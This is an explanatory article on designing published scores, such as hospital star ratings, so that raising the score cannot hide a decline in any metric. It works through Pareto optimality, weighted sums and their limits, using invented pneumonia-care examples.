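# Designing one score or several so that improving the score improves every performance metric

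## What should a score guarantee about the metrics it summarises?

Score design is the problem of condensing many measurements of performance into one or a few published scores when the organisations being scored will try to raise them. Public agencies and news publishers rate hospitals, schools and universities with such scores. In 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, condensed 52 measures into a single hospital rating of one to five stars, according to the Hospital IQR Program's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a briefing for hospitals. Such a rating informs patients, but it also gives hospital managers a reason to make changes that raise the score, whether or not patients would want those changes.

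Suppose an agency rates hospitals on their care of pneumonia patients by averaging two measurements. "Survival" is the percentage of these patients who are alive 30 days after admission, and "restraint" is the percentage who receive no unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital with 90 on survival and 50 on restraint has a score of 70. To raise it, the managers tell doctors to hold back antibiotics until a test confirms a bacterial infection. Restraint rises to 55, but some patients who need the drugs get them late, and survival drops to 86. The score rises to 70.5 even though four more patients in every hundred die within 30 days.

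The tension is real, although the numbers are invented. *Biomarkers in Pneumonia* reports that delaying antibiotics by more than four hours is associated with higher mortality, while over-prescription exposes patients to side effects and breeds resistant bacteria. Over-prescription is common enough for an agency to want to measure it. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults*, which covers two academic medical centres and 109 healthcare systems for US veterans, reports that an average of 40 to 55 percent of eligible patients had unjustifiably long courses. Withholding antibiotics from patients who don't need them causes no deaths, but the conflict arises because doctors cannot always tell in the first hours which patients those are.

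ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay critical of management by targets, reports that while the government was measuring waiting times in English emergency departments, hospital trusts moved extra staff there and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere. The measurement improved at the expense of patients it did not cover. Some trusts also put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds, which made the measurement itself false. That is a separate problem from score design, which assumes the measurements are accurate and concerns only how to combine them.

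The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a comment on audits of British universities. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by the law and turns the concern into two exact requirements on a score.

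### Metrics, profiles and dominance

A metric is one measured aspect of performance, oriented so that higher is better. Some raw hospital data, such as staff vaccination rates, already fit this definition, but death and readmission rates must be reversed, so that a death rate of 10 percent becomes a survival rate of 90 percent. Medicare reverses such measures for its hospital star rating, as described in the technical specification, *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Care Compare* (Venkatesh, Bagshaw and colleagues, 2023). Medicare also leaves out any measure for which the better direction is unclear.

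Readers of Kabra and colleagues also need to check whether higher values are better. The paper's formulas assume they are, but its worked examples use raw death rates and raw antibiotic overuse, which must be reversed before the formulas make sense. Reversing both metrics in a pair doesn't change the conclusions. If deaths from pneumonia and deaths from COVID-19 rise and fall together, so do the two survival rates. Reversing only one metric would change the answer. For example, survival and antibiotic use may well rise together, so they appear to agree until antibiotic use is reversed to measure restraint, which falls as survival rises.

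A hospital's profile, written f, is the list of its values on all d metrics. In the example, d is 2 and the hospital began with the profile (90, 50). The attainable set, F, contains every profile that a rated hospital could have. Suppose that five hospitals have similar patients and budgets, and that each could have reached any of the five profiles below but no others. Then F consists of those five profiles.

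| Hospital | Survival | Restraint | Average | Profiles that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | none |
| B | 88 | 60 | 74 | none |
| C | 86 | 70 | 78 | none |
| D | 86 | 55 | 70.5 | B, C |
| E | 90 | 40 | 65 | A |

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every metric and higher on at least one. B dominates D because it is higher on both metrics. C also dominates D, because the two are equal on survival and C is 15 points higher on restraint. We write f' ≥ f when every metric in f' is at least as high as the same metric in f, so f' dominates f when f' ≥ f and the two profiles differ.

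A and B are incomparable because A has better survival and B has better restraint. To rank them, someone has to decide how much restraint a point of survival is worth, since the metrics alone don't determine this. Unlike two different numbers, one of which is always larger, two different profiles are often incomparable, with neither dominating the other.

An attainable profile is Pareto-optimal if no attainable profile dominates it. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, but D and E are not. A hospital at D could move to B and gain on both metrics, and a hospital at E could move to A and gain 10 points of restraint without losing any survival. A Pareto-optimal profile can still be poor on one metric. A hospital at A gives half its pneumonia patients antibiotics they do not need, though it cannot improve restraint without lowering survival. Whether a profile is Pareto-optimal also depends on F. If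 a new diagnostic test made (91, 72) attainable, that profile would dominate all five, and A, B and C would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

### Two things to ask of a score

A score S turns a profile f into a published summary S(f) of k numbers. The average in the table has k = 1, so it is a scalar score. If an agency publishes survival and restraint side by side, k = 2.

Kabra and colleagues call their first requirement the improvement objective. For every pair of attainable profiles f and f',

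if S(f') ≥ S(f), then f' ≥ f.

Whenever any metric gets worse, at least one of the published scores must get worse too. Readers who see every score hold steady or rise can then conclude that no metric has fallen.

The average fails this test. When the hospital in the opening example moved from A to D, its movement direction (the list of changes in its metrics) was −4 on survival and +5 on restraint. The average, which was the only published number, rose by 0.5 even though survival fell.

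The condition also covers ties, because it applies whenever one score is "at least as high" as another. If the agency published survival alone, C and D would both score 86, so a hospital could move from C to D and lose 15 points of restraint with no change in its score. When two profiles have equal scores, the condition applies in both directions, so each must be at least as high as the other on every metric, which makes them identical. A score that meets the improvement objective therefore never gives two different attainable profiles the same summary.

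The standard is demanding, and it ignores the size of gains and losses. A loss of a tenth of a point on one metric counts as a failure even if another metric gains twenty points. The standard still allows trade-offs. If the agency publishes both metrics, a hospital may still move from A to B, but readers will see one metric fall as the other rises.

Whether a score can meet the standard depends heavily on which metric profiles are attainable. Kabra and colleagues give an example with three attainable profiles, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3). Publishing only the first metric is enough in this case because each profile dominates the one before it, so a hospital cannot raise the first metric without raising the second.

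The second requirement, the optimality objective, concerns only the best scores. A profile is Pareto-optimal in the scores if no other attainable profile has every score at least as high and some score higher. For a scalar score this simply means having the highest attainable score. The objective is that every profile that is Pareto-optimal in the scores should be Pareto-optimal in the metrics:

ParetoOpt(S) ⊆ ParetoOpt(F).

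The average passes because its highest value is 78, at C, and nothing dominates C. Survival alone fails because A and E share the top value of 90, so a hospital that cared only about its rating could settle at E, even though A has the same survival and 10 more points of restraint.

The objective requires every top-scoring profile to be Pareto-optimal, but the converse need not hold. Under the average, for example, A and B are Pareto-optimal but do not have top scores. An agency may therefore favour one trade-off over others and still meet the objective.

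The average thus satisfies the optimality objective but violates the improvement objective on the same five profiles. The improvement objective covers every move a hospital might make, from any starting point. The optimality objective covers only where a hospital ends up if it raises its score as far as possible. A hospital that follows the average upwards from A may pass through D and B before it reaches C, with scores of 70, 70.5, 74 and 78. C meets the optimality objective, but the first step, from A to D, takes the hospital from a Pareto-optimal profile to a dominated one. If the money ran out or the managers gave up at that point, the hospital would stay at D with a higher score than it started with. Most hospitals are presumably still partway along such a path, which is a good reason to care about the improvement objective, the stronger of the two guarantees.

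Kabra and colleagues trace the two objectives to two kinds of rater. They say Medicare wants better scores to bring improvement in every metric. They connect optimality with US News, which publishes a well-known hospital ranking and, on their account, wants hospitals to use resources efficiently. A hospital is efficient in this sense when it can't improve one metric without worsening another.

### What form the score may take

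Publishing every metric meets both objectives, since the scores are then the metrics themselves. But hospitals report on hundreds of metrics, so the full list would not be a useful summary. The design problem is therefore to find the smallest number of scores, k, that still gives the guarantee, and the answer depends on which formulas the agency is willing to use. Kabra and colleagues study three restrictions on these formulas, all of which make each score a weighted sum of the metrics. This can be written as S(f) = Af, where A is a table of weights with one row for each score and one column for each metric. For the average of two metrics, A has the single row (½, ½).

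The tightest restriction is selection, where each published number is one of the metrics and the agency chooses only which ones to publish. Each row of A then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, with the row (1, 0), the agency publishes survival. Patients and managers who understand the metric need no further explanation of the score.

Monotone weighted sums give the agency more room. It may combine metrics, provided that no score falls when no metric falls:

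if f' ≥ f, then S(f') ≥ S(f).

Monotonicity is the converse of the improvement objective. It means a hospital can be sure that improving every metric will never lower its rating. Under the improvement objective, patients can be sure that no metric has declined if none of the numbers in the rating has fallen. The average is monotone but doesn't give patients this assurance, as the move from A to D showed.

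Weights that are zero or positive always produce a monotone score. A negative weight sometimes does too, because the condition applies only to attainable profiles. In one example from Kabra and colleagues, the first of two metrics always changes by twice as much as the second. When the second improves by one point, the first improves by two, so the score "first minus second" rises by one.

The loosest restriction allows weighted sums with any signs and drops monotonicity, so a score can fall when a metric improves. For example, if one published score is survival minus half of restraint, a hospital in the table that moves from D to C keeps the same survival and gains 15 points of restraint, but its score drops from 58.5 to 51. Most agencies would not want to defend that to the hospital. Such scores are still worth studying because negative weights can reduce the number of scores that the improvement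 objective requires. Comparing the two kinds of weighted sum shows how many additional scores are needed to keep monotonicity.

Agencies have practical reasons to keep scores simple. Kabra and colleagues cite interpretability and the duty to report publicly, and Medicare's own documents support this. The federal regulation on the star rating (eCFR) lists transparency of the method among its guiding principles and prescribes a weighted sum with fixed positive weights. For combining related measures, a simple average suited the expert panel and others whom the agency consulted. Venkatesh and colleagues report that they favoured a method that people could easily understand and that hospitals could use to find where to improve.

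A score can be easy to understand and still be unsafe to pursue, as the simple average in the pneumonia example showed. Kabra and colleagues find that the improvement objective usually requires more than one score, so changing the weights would not fix the problem in general.

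## Why can no single number guarantee that every metric improves?

The obstacle has nothing to do with weights. A scalar score puts every two profiles in order, even when they are incomparable.

Suppose a scalar score S meets the improvement objective, and take any two attainable profiles, f and g. Since S(f) and S(g) are real numbers, either S(f) ≥ S(g) or S(g) ≥ S(f). The improvement objective requires f ≥ g in the first case and g ≥ f in the second. Either way, one profile is at least as high as the other on every metric, so f and g are comparable. Therefore, if the attainable set contains even one incomparable pair, no scalar score can meet the objective.

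The argument uses only the fact that the order of numbers is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. It therefore applies to any method that places every hospital on one scale from worst to best, whether that is a weighted average, an elaborate formula or the private judgement of an expert panel. The metrics don't have to be numerical either. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of methods for partially ordered data, gives an example with four indicators, each with four grades. The profiles (3, 3, 4, 2) and (4, 3, 3, 2) are incomparable even if we don't know how much a grade is worth.

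Kabra and colleagues reach the same conclusion for weighted sums only, through a theorem that gives the number of sums the objective requires. The argument from completeness covers every formula, but it shows only that one score is too few, not how many would be enough. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) had earlier proved a minimum for any formula in the case where every combination of metric values is attainable. If the published scores all hold steady or rise exactly when all d metrics do, there must be at least d scores. They were comparing optimisation algorithms, but the theorem is about lists of numbers, so it applies to hospitals too.

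### Four ways to rank the same two profiles

Take two new profiles, A = (60, 60) and B = (90, 50), with survival first and restraint second. (These letters replace the ones in the earlier table.) The profiles are incomparable, but an agency could still rank them in many ways, including these four.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Higher profile | Loss from moving to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 120 | 140 | B | 10 points of restraint |
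| Product | 3,600 | 4,500 | B | 10 points of restraint |
| Minimum | 60 | 50 | A | 30 points of survival |
| Survival, with restraint only to break ties | 60 | 90 | B | 10 points of restraint |

Whichever profile ranks higher, a hospital that moves to it does worse on one metric. Using the minimum as the score rewards the largest loss in the table, even though a hospital can raise its minimum only by improving its weakest metric.

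Adjusting the weights in the sum only changes which metric can get worse. If survival has weight w and restraint has weight 1 − w, then A scores 60 and B scores 50 + 40w. B scores higher than A when w is above ¼ and lower when w is below ¼. At exactly ¼ both score 60, so a hospital can switch from A to B, or from B to A, and do worse on one metric without changing its score.

An agency can also rank profiles without weights. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* describes rankings that analysts derive from the pattern of dominance. A simple version would score each profile by how many attainable profiles it dominates. Among the five hospitals in the earlier table, (90, 50) dominates one other profile and (86, 55) dominates none. A hospital that moved from (86, 55) to (90, 50) would raise its score from 0 to 1 but lose 5 points of restraint.

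### One number can contain every metric and still mislead

A single number can preserve every metric, so lost information does not explain the failure. A sum does lose information, since many different profiles add up to 140, but a score that interleaves the metrics' digits does not. Such a score takes survival and restraint as two-digit percentages and lists the tens digit of survival, the tens digit of restraint, then the two units digits in the same order. A becomes 6600 and B becomes 9500, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both metrics.

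This code is also monotone. If one profile dominates another, the first digit where their codes differ comes from a metric on which the dominating profile is higher, so that profile has the higher code. But a hospital that moves from A to B raises its code from 6600 to 9500 while losing 10 points of restraint. Readers who only check which code is higher will miss this loss, although they could find it by decoding both numbers.

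Zitzler and colleagues use the same trick to pack several profiles into one number, and they consider it of more theoretical than practical interest. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) studies such codes in general. An injective monotone is a function that respects an order and gives different values to any two items that are not equivalent in the order. The paper proves that one exists whenever a countable family of functions can reproduce the order exactly. It also notes that no single function can capture all the information in an order that leaves some pairs unranked.

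Economists face the same problem with people who cannot rank every pair of options, and solve it with several functions. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes the standard approach, called a multi-utility. One option ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in a family gives it at least as high a value. For dominance, the metrics themselves are such a family. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) applies the approach to financial risk and notes that decisions with multiple criteria naturally produce preferences of this kind.

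A single function can still reproduce the order in one direction, by scoring each profile above all the profiles it dominates. *Coordinate-free utility theory* cites Szpilrajn's theorem that any partial order extends to one that ranks every pair. The extension preserves the original rankings, but it also has to rank the incomparable pairs, and the original order gives no basis for ranking them.

If a monotone scalar score rises, at least one metric must have improved. Otherwise the old profile would have been at least as high as the new one on every metric, and the score could not have risen. Zitzler and colleagues found a similar limit on most of the quality measures in their field. A better value on such a measure shows at best that one result is not worse than another, so the two may be incomparable. A higher score therefore gives a patient choosing a hospital little assurance, since the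 metric that improved may not be the one the patient needs.

### When one number is enough

Only incomparable pairs of attainable profiles can prevent a single number from meeting the improvement objective. If every two attainable profiles are comparable, any weighted sum with a positive weight on every metric meets it.

To prove this, suppose that S(f') ≥ S(f) but some metric is lower in f' than in f. The two profiles are comparable, so f must dominate f'. Every term in the weighted sum for f is then at least as large as the matching term for f', and at least one is larger, so S(f) > S(f'). This contradicts the assumption, so no metric can be lower in f'. Together with the argument from completeness, this shows that a scalar score can meet the improvement objective if and only if no two attainable profiles are incomparable.

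The earlier example from Kabra and colleagues, with the profiles (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), satisfies the condition. Publishing only the first metric works for these profiles, but it gives the second metric a weight of zero. If (2, 4) were also attainable, a hospital could slip from (2, 4) to (2, 3) with no change in its score. Giving every metric a positive weight avoids this risk. For example, the sum of the two metrics would fall from 6 to 5.

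Kabra and colleagues extend the example to any number of metrics. For four metrics, they use five profiles. The first has 0 on every metric and the second has 1 on every metric. To get each later profile, square the previous values, then add 1 to the first metric, 2 to the second, 3 to the third and 4 to the fourth. The third profile is therefore (2, 3, 4, 5), and the last is (26, 123, 364, 845). Each profile is higher than the one before it on all four metrics, so every available move raises all four or lowers all four, and the first metric is again enough. A count based on dimensions alone would call for four scores, because the profiles differ in four independent directions. That count assumes that a hospital can make small moves in every direction of variation, including moves that trade one metric for another, which these profiles don't allow.

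The attainable profiles can also form a continuous line. If survival from pneumonia and survival from COVID-19 always rise and fall together, a hospital's attainable profiles lie along a rising line, and any two points on it are comparable. Either metric could then serve as the score.

A single score can guarantee that every metric improves only if every pair of attainable profiles is comparable, meaning that one profile is at least as good as the other on every metric. This condition is very hard to meet with many metrics. If d metrics vary independently and exact ties are negligible, two profiles drawn at random are comparable with probability 2 × (½)^d, which is one half for two metrics and about 1 in 500 for ten. Real metrics often move together, which makes comparable pairs more likely, but one incomparable pair is enough to break the guarantee. A hospital probably has such a pair if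 its managers can move one nurse from work that supports one metric to work that supports another.

### Allowing incomparable profiles to tie

An agency might object that the improvement objective is too strict about ties. If a hospital's score stays the same, the agency has not told anyone that the hospital improved. Suppose, then, that it makes a weaker promise, which applies only when the score strictly rises:

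if S(f') > S(f), then f' ≥ f.

Two incomparable profiles, each better than the other on at least one metric, must have the same score. If one scored higher, a hospital could raise its score by moving to that profile while lowering a metric.

A score can sometimes meet the weaker objective that every metric improves whenever the score rises. Suppose the attainable profiles are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the agency gives them one, two, two and three stars. Any increase in stars then comes with gains on both metrics. No scalar score could meet the original objective here, because each of the two middle profiles is better than the other on one metric.

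Requiring incomparable profiles to tie also forces ties between profiles where one is better than the other. In the earlier example, A = (60, 60) and B = (90, 50) must have the same score. If a hospital at A improves its survival to 65 and keeps its restraint at 60, its new profile, (65, 60), dominates A but is still incomparable to B. The new profile must therefore have the same score as B, and so the same score as A, which means the hospital gets no credit for saving five more patients in every hundred.

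Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that two options can be unranked without being equally good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) recount Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument.

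Some philosophers reject this, arguing that one career may be better even if we can't tell which, or that the word "better" is too vague to settle such cases. These objections don't apply to the claim that (65, 60) and (90, 50) are incomparable, because anyone can check that by comparing the numbers. An agency can still believe that B is the better hospital overall and publish that judgement as a score, but it cannot also promise that a hospital with a rising score has lost nothing on any metric.

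When hospitals can trade metrics off freely, the ties spread to every profile. Suppose there are at least two metrics and each can take any value strictly between a lower and an upper limit, whatever the values of the others. Mathematicians call such a set an open box. Take any two profiles in it, f and g. Because neither profile reaches a limit on any metric, there is room in the box for a third profile, h, whose first metric is higher than in both f and g and whose second metric is lower than in both. This makes h incomparable to f and also to g, so

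S(f) = S(h) = S(g).

Because f and g were chosen arbitrarily, the score must be the same everywhere in the box. With limits of 0 and 100, for example, (60, 60) and (70, 70) must both tie with (80, 50), even though (70, 70) is 10 points higher than (60, 60) on both metrics. The agency keeps its promise only because the score never rises. Zitzler and colleagues make a similar observation about a comparison method that never declares one result better than another. Such a method produces no false claims, but it also misses every improvement.

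Kabra and colleagues assume that Medicare's percentage metrics can take any value from 0 to 100, including both limits, as real percentages can. Including the limits helps very little, because it only lets a hospital with 100 on every metric score above all others and a hospital with 0 on every metric score below them. All other hospitals must still tie. Even a profile on the edge of the box, such as (100, 40), is incomparable to profiles inside it, such as (90, 50), so it must share their score. The weaker promise thus allows at most three grades, and practically every hospital would receive the middle one.

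### Stars and other coarse bands

Star ratings create ties on purpose, so they might seem suited to the weaker promise. The promise holds for bands exactly when, on every metric, the lowest value in a higher band is at least as high as the highest value in any lower band. The four-profile example meets this condition, since the three-star hospital has 3 on both metrics and no two-star hospital has more than 2 on either.

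Bands based on an average generally don't guarantee that every metric improves when the rating rises. If a fourth star requires an average of 65, hospital A with an average of 60 gets three stars and hospital B with an average of 70 gets four, even if B scores 10 points lower on restraint. Wider bands would produce fewer misleading rises, because fewer changes would cross a boundary, but they would also hide more losses. A hospital could fall from (90, 50) to (85, 46), which is worse on both metrics, and keep its fourth star with an average of 65.5.

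Medicare's top hospital rating has similarly failed to guarantee good performance on every measure. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, announced that hospitals in the lowest quarter on its group of safety measures could no longer receive five stars. The agency calculated from 2024 data that this cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 out of 2,847 hospitals, all of which would otherwise have had five stars, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. Five stars therefore did not guarantee even average safety, though the figure compares different hospitals and so is not evidence that any of them let safety slip to gain a star. The cap excludes the worst cases, but a five-star hospital just above the lowest quarter can still be less safe than many four-star hospitals. To pass the test for bands, Medicare would have to ensure that every five-star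 hospital did at least as well as every four-star hospital on every measure in the rating, including safety.

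## Can a single number at least lead to Pareto-optimal performance?

An agency that publishes one number usually has to give up the improvement objective, but it can still meet the optimality objective by using any weighted sum that gives every metric a positive weight. It does not need to know which profiles are attainable.

To prove this, let f* be an attainable profile with the highest score, and suppose that some attainable profile f dominates it. Since every weight is positive, f has a larger weighted sum than f*. This contradicts the choice of f*, so f* is Pareto-optimal. Kabra and colleagues credit this result to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. They also prove that a monotone score meets the optimality objective whenever it meets the improvement objective.

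The argument works for any score that ranks every profile above the profiles it dominates. The product of two positive metrics has this property, and so does the code that interleaves the metrics' digits. The minimum does not, because (60, 60) and (60, 90) both score 60.

The weights still matter because they determine which Pareto-optimal profile scores highest. The table below gives the weighted averages of the five hospitals from the first example under four weightings of survival against restraint.

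| Hospital (survival, restraint) | Equal weights | 5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90, 50) | 70 | 83.3 | 86 | 90 |
| B (88, 60) | 74 | 83.3 | 85.2 | 88 |
| C (86, 70) | 78 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86 |
| D (86, 55) | 70.5 | 80.8 | 82.9 | 86 |
| E (90, 40) | 65 | 81.7 | 85 | 90 |

The two dominated profiles, D and E, never have the top score when both weights are positive. If restraint has no weight, E ties with A for first place, but even a tiny weight on restraint breaks the tie in A's favour.

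A zero weight causes problems only when profiles tie for the top score, as they do here. If a single profile has the top score and no weight is negative, that profile is Pareto-optimal even if some weights are zero, because any profile that dominated it would score at least as high. Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, gives an extreme example in which one metric has the same value everywhere. If that metric gets all the weight, every attainable profile ties for the top score, however bad it is on the other metric.

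Positive weights also limit how favourable a trade between metrics can be for a hospital that already has the top score. If survival has weight 9 and restraint has weight 1, for instance, such a hospital cannot gain a point of restraint by giving up less than a ninth of a point of survival, since that trade would raise its score. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, calls a Pareto-optimal profile properly efficient if there is a single number M such that any gain on one metric comes with a loss on some other metric of at least 1/M times the gain. Geoffrion proves that every maximiser of a positively weighted sum is properly efficient. With d metrics, M can be d − 1 times the largest ratio between two of the weights.

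### Publishing selected metrics

An agency that publishes only existing metrics, without combining them, has more difficulty meeting the optimality objective. Publishing survival alone amounts to giving every other metric a weight of zero, so a dominated profile can again tie for the top score.

Kabra and colleagues show that r metrics are always enough, where r is the dimension of variation, the number of independent directions in which attainable profiles can differ. For example, if a hospital's third metric is always the average of its first two, then r is at most 2. The agency has to choose r metrics that together determine all the others.

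To prove this, suppose a profile f* is Pareto-optimal in the r published metrics, but some attainable profile f dominates it on the full list. Then f is at least as high as f* on each published metric. It cannot be higher on any of them, or f* would not be Pareto-optimal in those metrics. So f and f* agree on every published metric, and since these determine the rest, they are the same profile. This contradicts the assumption that f dominates f*.

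Sometimes far fewer than r metrics are enough. Kabra and colleagues compare three attainable sets, which are easiest to picture with two metrics. Here, survival is on the horizontal axis and restraint is on the vertical axis, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

In the first case, the attainable profiles fill a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The frontier, meaning the set of all Pareto-optimal profiles, is the upper right edge. If the agency publishes only survival, the right-hand corner, (1, 0), is the only profile with the top score. It lies on the frontier, so one metric is enough to lead to Pareto-optimal performance.

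The same is true for a disc of radius 1. Its frontier is the upper right quarter of the circle, and its rightmost point, again (1, 0), is the only profile with the highest survival.

On a square, the frontier shrinks to the top right corner, (1, 1), where both metrics are highest. Publishing survival alone now gives the top score to the entire right edge, including (1, −1), where restraint is lowest. The agency has to publish both metrics, although a single weighted sum with positive weights would lead hospitals to (1, 1).

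With d metrics, publishing one is still enough on the higher-dimensional versions of the diamond and the disc, but a cube requires all d. If the agency leaves any metric out, a hospital can have the best possible scores while that metric is at its minimum. Kabra and colleagues use the cube to model Medicare's percentage metrics. If the 52 measures in the hospital star rating could vary independently, as in a cube, an agency that refused to combine metrics would have to publish all 52 to meet an objective that one weighted sum could meet.

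All three sets vary in d independent directions, so r cannot explain why they need different numbers of metrics. The number needed depends on the edge of the attainable set, particularly on whether many profiles share the highest value of a published metric. Kabra and colleagues leave open which properties of the attainable set determine the smallest number in general. In practice, a metric that many hospitals can raise to 100 percent, however they perform on other metrics, is a poor choice to publish alone.

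The disc also shows how little Pareto-optimality can mean. If the disc has a radius of 100 points, a hospital that has maximised its survival sits at (100, 0). It could gain 10 points of restraint by giving up about half a point of survival, and the first of those 10 points would require giving up only 0.005 points. As the step shrinks, the ratio of restraint gained to survival lost grows without limit. The hospital's profile is therefore Pareto-optimal but not properly efficient in Geoffrion's sense. No score with positive weights on both metrics would lead a hospital there.

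### Giving every Pareto-optimal profile the top score

An agency that wants to reward efficiency without imposing its own trade-off might object that equal weights rank hospital A below hospital C, although both are Pareto-optimal. It could demand the reverse of the optimality objective, that every profile that is Pareto-optimal in the metrics should also be Pareto-optimal in the scores:

ParetoOpt(F) ⊆ ParetoOpt(S).

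For a scalar score, this means every profile on the frontier must have the top score, so the score must be constant along the frontier.

A weighted sum can do this only if the frontier lies in a single hyperplane, which is a line for two metrics and a plane for three. The five hospitals happen to meet this condition. From A to B and from B to C, survival falls by 2 points and restraint rises by 10, so the three profiles lie on a line, and weights of 5 to 1 give them all 83.3. Any other ratio of positive weights gives either A or C the highest score. Equal weights work on the diamond for the same reason.

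On the disc no weights work, because the frontier is curved and each set of positive weights gives the top score to a single point on the arc. A different formula can succeed if both metrics start at zero, so that the attainable set is only the upper right quarter of the disc. The agency can then use the distance from the origin,

S(f) = √(f₁² + f₂²),

which is 1 everywhere on the arc and less than 1 inside it. This score meets the optimality objective and its reverse. It would fail on the full disc, where the worst possible survival, at (−1, 0), also lies at a distance of 1.

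The agency has to know the frontier to choose such a formula. Suppose it uses the distance from the origin, but restraint can reach only 0.8, so the frontier is part of an ellipse from (1, 0) to (0, 0.8). Only a hospital at (1, 0) then gets the top score, and a hospital at the other end of the frontier scores 0.8.

When the attainable set is a known, finite list, one method works whatever the set's shape. The agency scores each hospital as minus the number of attainable profiles that dominate its own. A, B and C then score 0, E scores −1 and D scores −2. If a new diagnostic test made (91, 72) attainable, A, B and C would each drop to −1 without any change in their care.

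### Frontier profiles that no weights can reach

An agency might accept that its weights favour one part of the frontier, as long as it can choose which part. It would then want every Pareto-optimal profile to have the top score under some set of weights. This is possible for A, B and C, but a small change to B makes it impossible.

Suppose that B's survival is 87 instead of 88. The three profiles are now (90, 50), (87, 60) and (86, 70), and all three are still Pareto-optimal. Let restraint have a weight of 1 and survival a weight of w. The scores are then

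A: 90w + 50
B: 87w + 60
C: 86w + 70.

B scores at least as high as A only if w is at most 10/3, and at least as high as C only if w is at least 10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B can never have the top score. As w rises past 5, the top score switches from C to A. An agency that wants hospitals to choose the compromise at B cannot get them to do so by adjusting the weights.

All profiles with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and raising the score slides the line outwards without changing its slope. The attainable profiles it touches last have the top score. B lies in a dent, behind the line that joins A and C, so whatever its slope, the sliding line passes B before it has passed both A and C. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for the general rule that weighted sums reach all parts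 of the frontier only when the frontier is convex, meaning here that it has no dents.

Weighted sums can miss most of a frontier that has dents. In one of Grasmair's examples, the Pareto-optimal profiles form a continuous curve, but weighted sums with positive weights reach only its two ends and one point in the middle. The middle point ties for the top score when the weights are exactly equal.

Whether a hospital faces a dent depends partly on whether it can mix policies. If it could treat half its pneumonia patients under A's policy and half under C's, and each policy gave the same results as before, it would reach (88, 60). That profile dominates (87, 60), so the dent would disappear. A hospital that must choose a single protocol or buy a single machine may be unable to mix policies.

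Geoffrion's converse theorem states this condition precisely. Any blend of two feasible choices must also be feasible, and must do at least as well on every metric as the average of the two results, weighted in the same proportions. Under these assumptions, every properly efficient profile has the top score for some positive weights. The ends of the arc on the disc are not properly efficient, so they require a zero weight, but the agency can use positive weights to bring hospitals as close to them as it likes.

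The agency may know that suitable weights exist without knowing what they are. In *Pareto Analysis in Multiobjective Optimization Using the Colinearity Theorem and Scaling Method*, Kasprzak and Lewis (2001) work backwards from a chosen Pareto-optimal profile to the weights that would make it optimal. They first fit a polynomial to the frontier using simulations, so their method too depends on knowing what is attainable.

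Other formulas can select a profile in a dent. Grasmair describes the Chebyshev method, which judges a profile by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is (90, 70) and the weights are 10 for survival and 3 for restraint, A's largest weighted shortfall is 60, because it falls 20 points short on restraint. C's is 40, because it falls 4 points short on survival. The altered B falls short by 3 points on survival and 10 on restraint, each giving a weighted shortfall of 30, so it ranks first. With suitable weights, the method can put any Pareto-optimal profile first.

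However, the Chebyshev score can fail the optimality objective. If (89, 60) were also attainable, it would tie with (87, 60) despite having two more points of survival, because the largest weighted shortfall would be 30 for both. Adding a small positive multiple of the sum of the metrics to the score would break the tie and restore the guarantee, because the score would then rise with every improvement.

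### Tracing a frontier from noisy data

An organisation that makes its own choices can use weighted sums to map the frontier before it settles on a trade-off. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a policymaker who selects individual cases, such as loan applicants or videos to recommend, and cares about total profit and total welfare. Selecting a case adds p to profit and w to welfare, and either number can be negative. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the policymaker selects every case for which

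(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

This rule maximises the weighted sum of total profit and total welfare. As α rises from 0 to 1, the results move along the frontier from the highest profit to the highest welfare. The policymaker may also mix policies by using a lottery to select cases, so the frontier never curves inward.

In practice p and w are usually unknown, and the policymaker has to put predictions in their place. Rolf and colleagues prove that the rule remains the best available use of the predictions if they are calibrated. This means that among cases with the same pair of predictions, the true profit and welfare equal the predicted values on average. Even then, perfect knowledge would usually allow better results. Without calibration, the weighted sum of total profit and total welfare, both averaged per case, falls short of its best possible value by at most

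(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w),

where the errors count as positive whether the prediction is too high or too low. Noise therefore weakens the optimality guarantee. Another policy may dominate the chosen one, but its advantage in the weighted sum can be no larger than this bound.

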